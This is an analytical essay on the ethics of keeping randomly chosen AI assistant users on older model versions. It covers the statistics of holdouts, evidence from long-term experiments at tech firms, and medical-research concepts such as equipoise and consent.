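# The ethics of withholding AI model improvements from randomized holdout users

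## What a holdout group is and what it keeps from users

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users whom a company keeps on an older version of its product, usually for months, after everyone else has received the new one. Companies use holdout groups to learn how changes affect people over a longer period than an ordinary test covers. When the product is an AI assistant, the older version may be a weaker model or one that lacks a fix everyone else has received. Users in the group usually do not know they are in it. The ethical question is when a company may do this and what it owes the users it holds back.

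Suppose an AI assistant has 100 million users. In January the company picks 1% of them at random, a million people, and keeps them on the January model until July. Everyone else gets a newer model in March, a safety fix in April and another new model in May. A safety fix is a change meant to reduce a recognised harm rather than add ability or convenience. This one stops the assistant from encouraging self-harm when users talk about hurting themselves. In July the company compares the two groups on outcomes such as how lonely people report feeling and how often they come back, and then moves the million onto the current version.

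Statsig's *Holdouts*, documentation from a firm that sells experimentation software, gives 1% to 2% of users as the typical share and describes measuring effects over months. The firm's blog post *Don't be a Holdout holdout* describes product teams at Facebook that hold out 1% to 5% of users for half a year, release them, and start again with a new group.

### Why the company draws lots

Without a holdout, the company could only compare its users in July with the same users in January, and much else changes in six months. Tribbia (2026) of Google writes in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that a model launch tends to coincide with marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal swings in demand, so a rise in use after the launch may have little to do with the model. Changes in loneliness are even harder to attribute to the model, because loneliness also varies with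 the weather, the economy and the school year.

Comparing people who took up the new model with people who did not has a different problem, which is that the two groups may already differ in other ways. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft Office 365 in which users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users encounter more crashes and are also more likely to stay. The same problem arises in AI research. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a study in which heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes, and notes that this does not show the extra use caused the harm, because the study did not randomise how much people used the system.

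Random assignment deals with both problems. Because it doesn't depend on age, mood, occupation or habits, two groups this large will contain almost the same mix of people, and a hard winter or a recession will affect both alike. Kohavi and Longbotham add that the old and new versions have to run at the same time, and that each user has to stay on the same version from visit to visit.

The estimated effect is then the average outcome among people on the new version minus the average among people on the old one. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that both groups start at an average of 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale in January, and that by July the users with the newer models average 43 and the held-out users 42. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all three points to the new models. But the held-out users rose by two points without them, so the estimated effect is one point.

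A small holdout makes the comparison between the two versions less precise. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper on how LinkedIn runs its experiments, gives the variance of the comparison as proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users on one of the versions. This is 4 for an even split and about 101 for a 1% holdout, so the margin of error is roughly five times as wide with the holdout. If a company with 100 million users holds back 1% and logs the outcome for everyone, the standard error is only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. With 100,000 users, a 1% holdout is a thousand people, and the standard error is about thirty times larger. A small company therefore has to hold back a larger share of its users to detect the same effect, and so does a large company that relies on questionnaires most people ignore.

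The one-point effect in the example is the difference between two versions of an assistant, not the effect of using AI. If the January model and its successors all made people ten points lonelier than they would be with no assistant, the holdout would show a difference of zero. So a company cannot rule out a harm from its product by pointing to a holdout in which old and new versions had the same results. To measure the effect of using AI, researchers have to take the assistant away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, where they assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one.

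### Tests, holdouts and staged rollouts

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares outcomes. A holdout is technically a long A/B test, but the term "A/B test" usually refers to a short experiment that a company runs before it decides on a release. Auer, Ros and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation*, a review of 128 papers, add that an A/B test changes only one thing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes typical tests of a model for the programming assistant, most of which ran for at least seven days and some for fourteen. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who brought together experts from 15 online platforms for *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that tests usually last from three days to three months and that each large platform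 runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. If the new version does better, everyone gets it, including the people who had the old one. Those people have usually gone without the new version for a few weeks, before anyone knew it was better.

A single-feature holdout begins after that decision. The company releases the feature but keeps a small share of users without it, to see whether the effect lasts. Xu and colleagues describe holdouts of this kind at LinkedIn, which might include 5% of users and usually last more than a month. Because the two groups differ only in that feature, the company can attribute any difference in outcomes to it. Xu and colleagues also report that in most cases teams let the holdout run for a long time and then shut it down without having learned anything. The held-out users in those cases went without the feature for nothing. Xu and colleagues advise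 against starting a holdout unless the team is clear about what it wants to find out.

In a holdout from all changes, the group receives none of the changes the company ships to part or all of the product. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) reports that LinkedIn did this with 2% of its members during a programme of more than 100 experiments. The longest holdouts have no planned end. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) mentions, as a common arrangement, a group of users to whom the company never releases new features. Companies use these holdouts to measure the combined effect of changes, which can interact. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which changes that each looked good in their own experiment made the product worse when combined over months.

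The invented case is a holdout from all changes, so the company cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. If the held-out million are less lonely in July, the cause could be the March model, the May model or, conceivably, the safety fix. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023), which proposes holdouts over a whole product as a check on what platforms do to public health, acknowledges this limitation. Each release also increases the loss to the people held out and makes the comparison less useful, because the old product becomes less like the current one. Cancer trials that stay open for years have the same problem. In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) describe how ordinary treatment advances during the trial and leaves the comparison group with outdated care.

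A holdout resembles a staged rollout, since in both some users have the new version and others do not. A staged rollout releases the new version to a growing share of users so that faults surface before everyone is exposed. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) notes that Apple's App Store offers developers a seven-day schedule for this, and at LinkedIn the process took on average four steps of about six days each. The last users to get the new version wait days or weeks, which protects them because others encounter any faults first. A holdout lasts well after the company has satisfied itself that the new version works, and its users wait so that the company can measure the version's effects.

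Companies know this has drawbacks. GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments*, another software vendor's guide, lists first that some users miss out on improvements, and Sigerson and colleagues count the withheld "better experience" among the downsides to weigh. For language models, Tribbia calls a holdout on the old version the theoretical gold standard, but says many companies won't tolerate the operational problems and inconsistent product it brings. Those are mostly engineering and business concerns, and they don't settle what the held-out users are owed.

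### What exactly the company withholds

"The old version" can mean very different losses, and four of them need separate names.

An unproven improvement is a change that its makers expect to help, though nobody has yet shown that it does. Such expectations are often wrong. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve. Those ideas were mostly features of websites and software, and a new language model is probably more likely to help than a new page layout. Still, Tribbia says it is common for a model update to do well on benchmarks and then bring no gain in live tests with users. The March model in the invented case is an unproven improvement on the day of its release.

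A model is known to be better once that doubt is gone. The evidence has to come from its effects on users, not from benchmarks alone, and it has to show no offsetting loss for the people held out. The March model might reach this point by May, when the million held-out users still have two months to wait. A company that started out withholding a model it only guessed was better can therefore end up withholding a known benefit without anyone there making a new decision.

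Another kind of improvement is a fix for an established serious harm, where the company knows that the harm happens, that it is grave, and that the fix reduces it. The April fix meets this description, but many safety fixes don't, because the harm is slight or only suspected. Practitioners already treat fixes for serious, established harms as special, at least on paper. Spotify says in a glossary entry that most organisations exempt bug fixes and legal compliance from their holdouts, and that leaving held-out users without a critical safety feature "may not be acceptable". The entry describes common practice but gives no figures to support it.

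A contested change helps some users and makes the product worse for others, so it is unclear whether the holdout group or the group that gets the update is deprived. Suppose the May model writes better code but is less warm than the January model. A programmer in the holdout group misses the better code, while someone in that group who liked talking to the January model avoids a change she would have hated. Uneven releases are normal for language models. Tribbia bases a method on the fact that coding may improve a lot while creative writing improves only a little, and treats it as realistic that some abilities get worse.

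The ethical verdict may differ for each of the four. Someone could think it wrong to keep the April fix from a million people but see nothing wrong with making them wait for the March model. A holdout from all changes hides this difference because a single software setting withholds the fix and both models together.

### Consent, review and equipoise

The concepts for judging such cases come largely from medical and behavioural research. Informed consent means that a person voluntarily agrees to take part after the researchers explain what they will do, why, and what the risks are. In the invented case, the company has not asked any of the million users for consent.

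An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. The board can limit how the researchers proceed, and under certain conditions it can grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to run the study without asking the participants.

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation that protects people in research that federal agencies fund or conduct. Its text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The rule will therefore often not cover a holdout that a company funds itself to improve its own product, regardless of how the holdout affects the people in it.

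Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among informed experts about which of two options is better for the people assigned to them. Heynemann and colleagues trace this form of the idea to the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who proposed it for clinical trials in 1987. They explain that it appeals to people because, as long as the experts are uncertain, a doctor who lets chance choose the treatment is not knowingly giving anyone the worse one. Experts could be uncertain in this way about the March model on the day it came out, but they could hardly be uncertain about the April fix.

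## What long-term holdouts reveal that shorter tests miss

The best argument for a long holdout is that some changes look good after a month and bad after two years. The clearest public example comes from Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that push down poor material such as clickbait. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that after one month this group, the "minimal integrity holdout", was more active than other users by most measures. Its users saw around 0.4% more items, for example. After two years the group was less active than other users.

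Switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to carry advertising) had the biggest effect. A company that ended the test after a month would have found that people use the feed more without those terms, and might have removed them for everyone. But the one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document, the two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the later decline was.

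YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it tried to improve quality by lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. This account rests on a quotation in a book by the investor John Doerr.

Facebook had a similar experience in an experiment that ran for more than a year, in which it sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size.

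*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) offers an explanation for cases like these. Clicks and similar measures capture immediate appeal, and the most appealing content is often the most disappointing. Someone may click on misleading headlines every day for weeks before opening the app less often. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant and saw the same delay. People first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

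### Effects that grow for a year

An effect can also keep its direction and become much larger. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept those assignments fixed for all 21 months. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 10% had the usual four breaks with 1.5 ads. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

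In the final month of the experiment, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest ads listened for 1.8% more. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% early in the experiment and by 0.07% at the end, and the effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

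They also analysed ordinary listening data with standard statistical corrections to check whether Pandora had needed the experiment. Some of those analyses suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment it increased them, presumably because people paid to escape the ads.

How long a holdout needs to run depends on the outcome being measured. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that listening again took more than a year to stabilise, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. The half-year holdouts that some companies run would therefore have been long enough to measure Pandora's subscriptions but not its listening. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from an expert working group, recommends that platforms run holdouts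 for 12 months or more and publish the aggregated results.

### How often short tests mislead

Despite these examples, most people who run short tests for a living do not consider them unreliable in general. The August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues reports the views of 26 experts who met for a day to compare what their companies and universities had learned. Most of them did not think it was a common problem for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. They thought the public literature exaggerates how often such reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting to write about. The paper quotes Microsoft researchers who could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

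*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 variants from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of data to predict each variant's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the effect measured over those 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

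The 95% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. About 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so predicting no significant effect for every variant, without any data, would have been right 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which builds in some agreement. The 95% can only be approximate, because Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the early predictions were not significant. That is 7.5 points more than at 63 days, so the two readings must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

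The two-week prediction identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on two months of data. Of the changes that the prediction would have led Netflix to launch, 79% showed a significant benefit at two months, and none was significantly worse for the company's measure. The short test's mistakes were therefore missing good changes and launching some that did little. Netflix found this worthwhile because shorter tests let it run more of them. But two months is still a short time. At Pandora, the effect after two months was less than half of what it eventually became.

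Sigerson and colleagues think reversals are rare, but they still conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The two views are consistent, because a company has reason to rely on two-week results only if it has run some long experiments and found that early results predict later ones. Those experiments have to test similar changes, since early results that predict long-term effects for notifications may not do so for feed ranking.

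The experts also said that reversals are more likely with changes to the quality or relevance of content, which include the Facebook and YouTube feed experiments and Bing. They also named aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave, and certain pricing experiments. An AI company could therefore accept short tests for most changes and still need a long one for, say, an update that makes its assistant more agreeable. People might enjoy the flattery for a month before they noticed that the advice had got worse. This is an analogy from feeds and search engines, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist" for chatbots.

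Their claim that reversals are rare is the judgement of people who work with these experiments, and they say themselves that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects, good or bad, so the long-running ones are unrepresentative. Even if only one in a thousand experiments reversed (an invented rate), a company running 10,000 a year would draw the wrong conclusion ten times a year. The paper also covers only single changes, not holdouts from all changes, so it doesn't address the cases Spotify describes, where individually good changes made the product worse together.

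A change in the size of an effect can matter even when its sign stays the same. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper, distinguishes a novelty effect, where interest in something new wears off, from a primacy effect, where use grows as people get used to it. At Pinterest, according to Sigerson and colleagues, a new badge on the app raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that such shifts can lead to a wrong decision when a change improves one outcome and worsens another. Suppose a new model saves people a lot of time but makes them very slightly lonelier. If the effect on loneliness tripled over a year, as Pandora's effect on listening did, a tradeoff that looked acceptable in the first month might no longer be acceptable.

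### Use and revenue are poor guides to wellbeing

Almost all of this evidence concerns how much people used a product or how much money it made, and none of the results so far shows whether anyone was better or worse off. Users in Facebook's minimal integrity holdout may have become less active because the clickbait put them off. Some may also have found better things to do, in which case the decline was good for them. Usage is even more ambiguous for an AI assistant, since a rise could mean that the assistant has become more helpful or that people have become dependent on it.

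The few large studies that asked about wellbeing mostly found no effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to feed ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking, which favoured "meaningful social interactions", with a six-month holdout. It found no difference in general wellbeing. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so an average effect much larger than that is unlikely. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

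Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring from these results that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. The studies compared one version of a product with another over months, not years, and could not capture effects that reach people through their friends. But the results do suggest that a company looking for an effect on wellbeing should expect a small average one, which strongly influences how many people it will want to hold back.

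### How many people a holdout needs

When a company holds back 1% of its users, the comparison group is so large that the company knows its average almost exactly. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout. With n people in the holdout, the standard error of their average is 1/√n standard deviations.

By the usual convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The company also wants an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real ("80% power"), which requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 from zero. If d is the true effect in standard deviations and n is the number of people, then d = 2.8/√n, so n = 7.84/d², and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

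For outcomes that require a questionnaire, the last column of the table assumes that 5% of the held-out users respond.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Responses needed from the holdout | Holdout needed if 5% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 784 | 15,680 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 | 62,720 |
| 0.01 | 78,400 | 1,568,000 |

In the invented case of the assistant with 100 million users, the newer models made people one point lonelier on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation on that scale is 20 points, the effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and a holdout of about 63,000 users would be enough to detect it. The company held back a million, about sixteen times as many. The formula that companies use to justify large holdouts can also show that a holdout is too large.

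An average effect as small as 0.01 standard deviations may still matter, because it can conceal a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about feeds, where diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could consist of an effect of 0.5 on a tenth of users and none on the rest. If the company knew who belonged to that tenth, it could detect the effect with responses from just 32 of them, far fewer than it would need from users in general, but all 32 would be people at risk.

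Detecting rare and serious harms again requires holding out more people. Suppose one person in 10,000 suffers such a harm on the new version during the experiment, and the old version raises the rate by half. The standard deviation of this outcome is about 0.01, so the difference of 0.00005 is 0.005 standard deviations, and the formula calls for more than 300,000 held-out people. About 45 of them would suffer the harm on the old version, compared with about 30 if they had been given the new one. The company can therefore detect the difference only by letting about 15 more people come to harm. If it already had good evidence that the new version prevents the harm, it would be sacrificing those people for a more precise estimate.

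Running a holdout for longer shows how an effect develops, but companies still need large holdouts because extra time is a poor substitute for extra people. For almost all of LinkedIn's measures, running an experiment for more than a week adds little precision, so testing 10% of users for one week is more likely to give a significant result than testing 5% for two weeks. When Xu and colleagues asked people at LinkedIn to choose between the two, most picked the longer experiment.

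### What weakens a holdout of AI users

The formula assumes that held-out users actually experience the old version, that their outcomes don't depend on which version other people use, and that the company can observe those outcomes. All three assumptions are hard to meet in a holdout of AI users.

Many people use several assistants. A held-out user who finds the old model disappointing can open a competitor's app or use a newer model through her employer's account. If half of her AI use happens elsewhere and the effect is proportional to use, the measured effect is half as large and the company needs four times as many people to detect it. Pandora had a milder form of this problem because it varied the advertising only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. Goli and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may therefore be too low.

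Users also influence each other. In a 1% holdout, about 99% of the other users a held-out person knows are on the new version. If the new model leads people to confide in it and see less of their friends, held-out users lose company too, even though their own assistant hasn't changed. Both groups then become lonelier, so the difference between them understates the harm. Cunningham and colleagues note this limitation in several platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds, which measured the effects on the people reading the feed but not on their peers or the people who post.

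Some users leave altogether, possibly because of the version they were on. About 40% of the decline in listening at Pandora came from people who were no longer listening at all in the final month, and an analysis of active listeners alone would have missed them. Sadeghi and colleagues observe that the users with the longest exposure to a change are probably the most loyal, so a trend among them may reflect who stayed rather than what the change did. A company can count people who left as zero when it measures clicks or hours, but not when it measures loneliness. If it surveys only its remaining users, it has to assume that the same sorts of people left both groups. That assumption is weakest when one version is worse, and that is also when the company most needs an accurate result.

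The most serious harms may never appear in the company's logs. An assistant's maker can see that a user asked about stopping her medication, but not whether she stopped. If she never writes again, she may have recovered, switched to another product or come to harm. The data that logs do contain can also be misleading. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which a bug gave users a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept refreshing it. Questionnaires and interviews give better evidence of what happened to users, but only to those willing to answer. Studies with consenting volunteers can follow people more closely than logs do.

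Most of these problems mask a real difference more often than they create a false one. Clear evidence of harm from a holdout therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but the absence of a measured difference is only weak evidence of safety. Dropout is the exception because it can distort the result in either direction.

The long holdouts with the best results were run to answer a question that a shorter test could not. Xu and colleagues similarly say that a team at LinkedIn should be clear about what it wants to learn from a holdout and, in general, should strongly believe that people will respond to the feature differently over time. They reject using a holdout as a default last step or as a way to settle questions left over from earlier tests. They say it can help when the initial reaction to a feature takes a long time to fade, when users need time to discover the feature, or when a short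 test shows such a large gain that the company wants to know whether it will last before including it in financial forecasts.

None of those situations involves harm to users, but the rule applies here too. A company would satisfy it by saying, "We think the effect on loneliness grows after the third month, and we will change the model if it exceeds one point." Saying "We want to see how the new models affect people" would be too vague. From the first statement, the company can work out what to measure, how long to wait and how many people it needs, and an outsider can weigh the purpose of the study against what those people lose.

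## When withholding an improvement wrongs the people who miss it

A holdout can wrong the people in it even if it has a clear purpose and the right number of participants. Whether it does depends on what the company owed them, and there is a serious case that it owed them nothing beyond what they already had.

In the invented case, the million users on the January model still have the same assistant in July, so the company has taken nothing from them. It chose them by lot, so every user had the same 1% chance of missing out, and nobody was left out for being poor or unlikely to complain. The newer models might also have been worse. Most of the ideas Microsoft tested didn't help, so people who miss a batch of changes probably miss some bad ones. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, says that organisations already withhold things without running any trial. A pilot leaves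 out everyone who isn't in it, and a gradual launch makes most people wait.

### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer makes the best-known argument for this position in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She says people are wrong to be more suspicious of a company that randomises users between two versions than of one that rolls out either version, untested, to everybody. She calls this mistake the "A/B illusion".

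Her example, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015), is a chief executive who suspects that staff would save more for retirement if the company's letter about its savings plan told them what colleagues of their own age save. She may send everyone the old letter on a hunch, and she may equally send everyone the new one on a hunch. So nobody should be outraged, Meyer argues, if she sends each letter to half the staff and finds out which one helps. Without the experiment, the staff would still live under a policy whose effects nobody knows, and they could not have consented to unknown effects either. (Meyer and others have since run experiments on whether people really judge this way, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer.)

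Meyer limits her claim to low-risk experiments on how a company's own practices affect its continuing users or staff, and those people must stand to gain from the answer. Asking for consent must also be likely to spoil the result, not merely be inconvenient. Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent", meaning to get more money out of their customers, and Meyer replied that her argument doesn't cover those cases. Within these limits, she thinks companies may experiment and sometimes should. A company with inconclusive evidence that its product harms people would, in her view, be shirking its responsibility if it didn't try to find out. This reasoning could apply to a holdout that tests whether an assistant makes people lonelier.

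Meyer's argument depends on the premise that either option would be acceptable for everyone. This is true of the two letters, and of the March model on the day it comes out, since an AI company has no duty to release every model it builds. It is not true of the April fix, because the company could not defend leaving all 100 million users with an assistant that encourages self-harm when it has a remedy that works. Meyer's argument therefore doesn't help the company defend leaving one million users with that assistant. She allows for such cases, saying that some practices are wrong whatever a test would show and should be stopped. Her example is a social network that tries to skew an election.

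The argument also has a gap when both options are acceptable. An employer may pay a bonus to all its staff or to none, but if it pays 99% of them and draws lots for who goes without, the losers have a complaint they wouldn't have had if nobody had been paid. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, points out that random assignment distributes benefits as well as producing knowledge, so it raises questions of fairness that a purely scientific defence leaves out. In the savings example, the executive can answer the complaint by saying that she doesn't know which letter is better, but she needs a different answer once she does know.

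### Compared with what?

The claim that held-out users are no worse off compares their situation now with their situation before the improvement. Two episodes from medical research show what is wrong with that baseline and how hard it is to settle on a replacement.

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe what the disease did to them, while letting them believe they were being treated. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it. The men therefore had no effective treatment in 1950, just as they had none in 1935. If leaving people no worse off than before were enough to excuse withholding an improvement, it would excuse the researchers for withholding penicillin.

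The Tuskegee study resembles a holdout in one way that people often overlook. It began before there was a good cure for syphilis and continued after one arrived, just as a holdout can begin with an unproven model and continue after the company has a fix for a serious harm. In both cases the people in the study don't know what they are missing. Most other features differ. The Tuskegee researchers singled out poor Black men instead of selecting people at random, worked to keep them from getting treatment elsewhere, and let a deadly disease run for decades. Meyer sets Tuskegee apart because the researchers exposed a vulnerable group to risk for knowledge that was unlikely ever to benefit that group. A held-out user may benefit from what the company learns and can leave at any time, though she can't decide to leave because of a danger nobody has told her about.

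The dispute over HIV trials in the 1990s is a closer parallel. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) cut transmission of the virus from mother to child by about two-thirds. The full course was too expensive for many poor countries, so researchers there tested shorter, cheaper courses, several of them against a placebo. Marcia Angell attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, arguing that researchers may not give people nothing when they know of a treatment that works. Defenders replied that the women would have received no drug without the trials, and that their governments needed to know whether the affordable course was better than nothing.

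Both sides accepted that the women on placebo were no worse off than they would have been without the trial. They disagreed about whether researchers should compare these women's care with what was available locally or with the best care known anywhere. An AI company must similarly choose whether to compare held-out users with their own past or with everyone else, but it can't use the best defence of the HIV trials, which is that cost kept the full course from almost everyone in those countries. The company already gives the fix to 99 million people, could give it to the remaining million by changing a setting, and would have done so without the holdout.

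Withholding an improvement is better judged against what the company owes its current users regardless of any experiment than against what other users receive. If users had a claim to whatever others receive, every staged rollout and every paid tier with a better model would wrong somebody. The company plausibly owes users fixes for dangers it knows its product poses, because they rely on the product, they can't make the fix themselves, and only the company may know about the danger. It is much harder to argue that the company owes them its newest model.

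### Doing harm and allowing it

A defender of holdouts could concede all this and still say that the company merely fails to help. Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. For example, they think pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out, even if the person drowns either way. Others, especially consequentialists, think only the outcome matters, so it makes no difference to them whether withholding a fix counts as an act or an omission. They would weigh the extra people harmed against the people the knowledge will help.

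Anyone who accepts the distinction still has to decide which side of it a holdout falls on. The company plays an active part in what happens to a suicidal user in the holdout, even though leaving the old software alone looks like an omission and her distress usually began somewhere else. It runs the January model on its own servers every day, and that model produces the words that encourage her. The company also acted to keep the fix from her by excluding her from a release that would otherwise have reached her.

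The source of the harm seems to matter more here than whether the company changed anything. Suppose the May model is better than the January model at recognising a stroke from a description of symptoms. A held-out user who misses that advice suffers from a stroke the company did not cause, so withholding the May model from him is closer to failing to help. The April fix corrects a harm caused by the product itself. Withholding it means continuing to expose people to that harm, and the distinction between doing and allowing does little to excuse this.

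### Equipoise applied to software

Medical ethics has a more developed answer to when chance may decide who gets what. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, separates two ideas that had both been called equipoise. Theoretical equipoise exists when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced. A hunch or the results from the first pair of patients are enough to upset it, so a researcher who believes in a treatment enough to test it has usually lost theoretical equipoise before the trial begins. Clinical equipoise, as defined earlier, depends on the expert community as a whole, so it can exist even if every expert has a firm opinion. London, in *Varieties of equipoise*, describes a case in which each expert is free of doubt but they favour different treatments. Their disagreement is the uncertainty that research ought to reduce.

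Freedman thinks a trial may start if clinical equipoise exists and the trial, if successful, can be expected to end it. Even when experts disagree, then, a trial too weak or too artificial to change their minds is unethical. Equipoise, and with it the justification for the trial, ends once no open-minded expert who had seen the results would still choose the old treatment. Freedman says this may happen "well short of the original schedule". A company that decides in January not to look at its data until July therefore can't know in the meantime whether its holdout is still justified.

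The idea is harder to apply to an AI company because the evidence about an assistant's effects is mostly in the company's own logs, whereas medical experts argue over published evidence. Outside experts may disagree about a model only because they haven't seen the data, and in that case their disagreement doesn't justify withholding the improvement. The better test is whether informed people would still disagree after seeing the company's data.

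The other difficulty is that clinical equipoise rests on a doctor's duty to offer each patient the best known treatment. A company has no such duty to offer its users, say, better poetry, so the loss of equipoise does not by itself show that it has wronged anyone. Freedman quotes Paul Meier's view that "most of us would be quite willing to forgo a modest expected gain" so that others can learn something of value. Freedman considered this a counsel of desperation, partly because very ill patients may not feel so generous. Meier's view fits people waiting for better poetry well, but it is still a claim about what people would be willing to do, and the company hasn't asked its users.

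Experiments by governments and charities resemble holdouts more closely than clinical trials do, since they affect large populations and involve no doctor. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, finds difficulties in applying clinical equipoise to that field and defends policy equipoise, a version developed by the philosopher Douglas MacKay. It permits random assignment when the relevant experts are meaningfully uncertain about which policy is better. According to *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*, an essay from the impact evaluation organisation 3ie, no participant is then worse off, judged by what is known beforehand.

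The essay adds that withholding is less worrying when resources are scarce. The World Bank's *Should impact evaluation be justified by clinical equipoise or policy equipoise* makes the related point that, with finite resources, the question is how much benefit a programme brings and at what cost. An AI company could use this defence if it had only enough computing capacity to run a new model for some of its users, and a lottery would then be a fair way to choose them. A company that already runs the new model for 99% of its users can hardly claim that it lacks the capacity to serve the remaining 1%.

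Equipoise leads to a different conclusion for each of the four kinds of withheld change. Withholding an unproven improvement is the easy case to justify, because experts can be uncertain about the March model when it comes out, so neither group has a version they know to be worse. The company has shown that it prefers the new model by releasing it to 99 million people, but Freedman allows researchers a decided preference as long as competent colleagues don't share it.

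By May the company may know that the March model gives more accurate answers, but not whether a year of using it makes people lonelier. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay asks what "superior" means when one outcome is clear and others are not. If an effect on loneliness could plausibly outweigh the gain in accuracy, informed people can still disagree about which model is better overall. A company could abuse this reasoning, because some outcome is always unmeasured. It should therefore name the outcome in advance and say how large an effect would change the verdict. If it can't, it is withholding a known benefit, and how serious the wrong is depends on how much the benefit matters to the people who miss it.

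There is normally no equipoise about a fix for an established serious harm. Freedman says it would be unethical to run a trial of a treatment that has no support among experts, and no expert would support an assistant that encourages self-harm. Side effects could create equipoise, however. Suppose the April fix made the assistant end every conversation in which someone mentioned self-harm. It would stop the encouragement, but it might also cut off people who had nobody else to talk to. If experts who had seen the evidence were divided about whether that left users safer, a holdout might be defensible. The mere possibility of a side effect is not enough, since any fix could have one.

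A contested change can fail the test when everybody agrees on whom it helps and whom it hurts. If the May model is such a change, random assignment leaves some programmers with the old model, which is known to be worse for them. It also gives the new model to most of the people who liked the old one's warmth, since nearly all of them are outside the holdout, and that model is known to be worse for them. Freedman notes that results can disturb equipoise for a "definable subgroup" even when they don't for the rest. If the company can identify such people, or they can identify themselves, it has no good reason to assign them a model at random.

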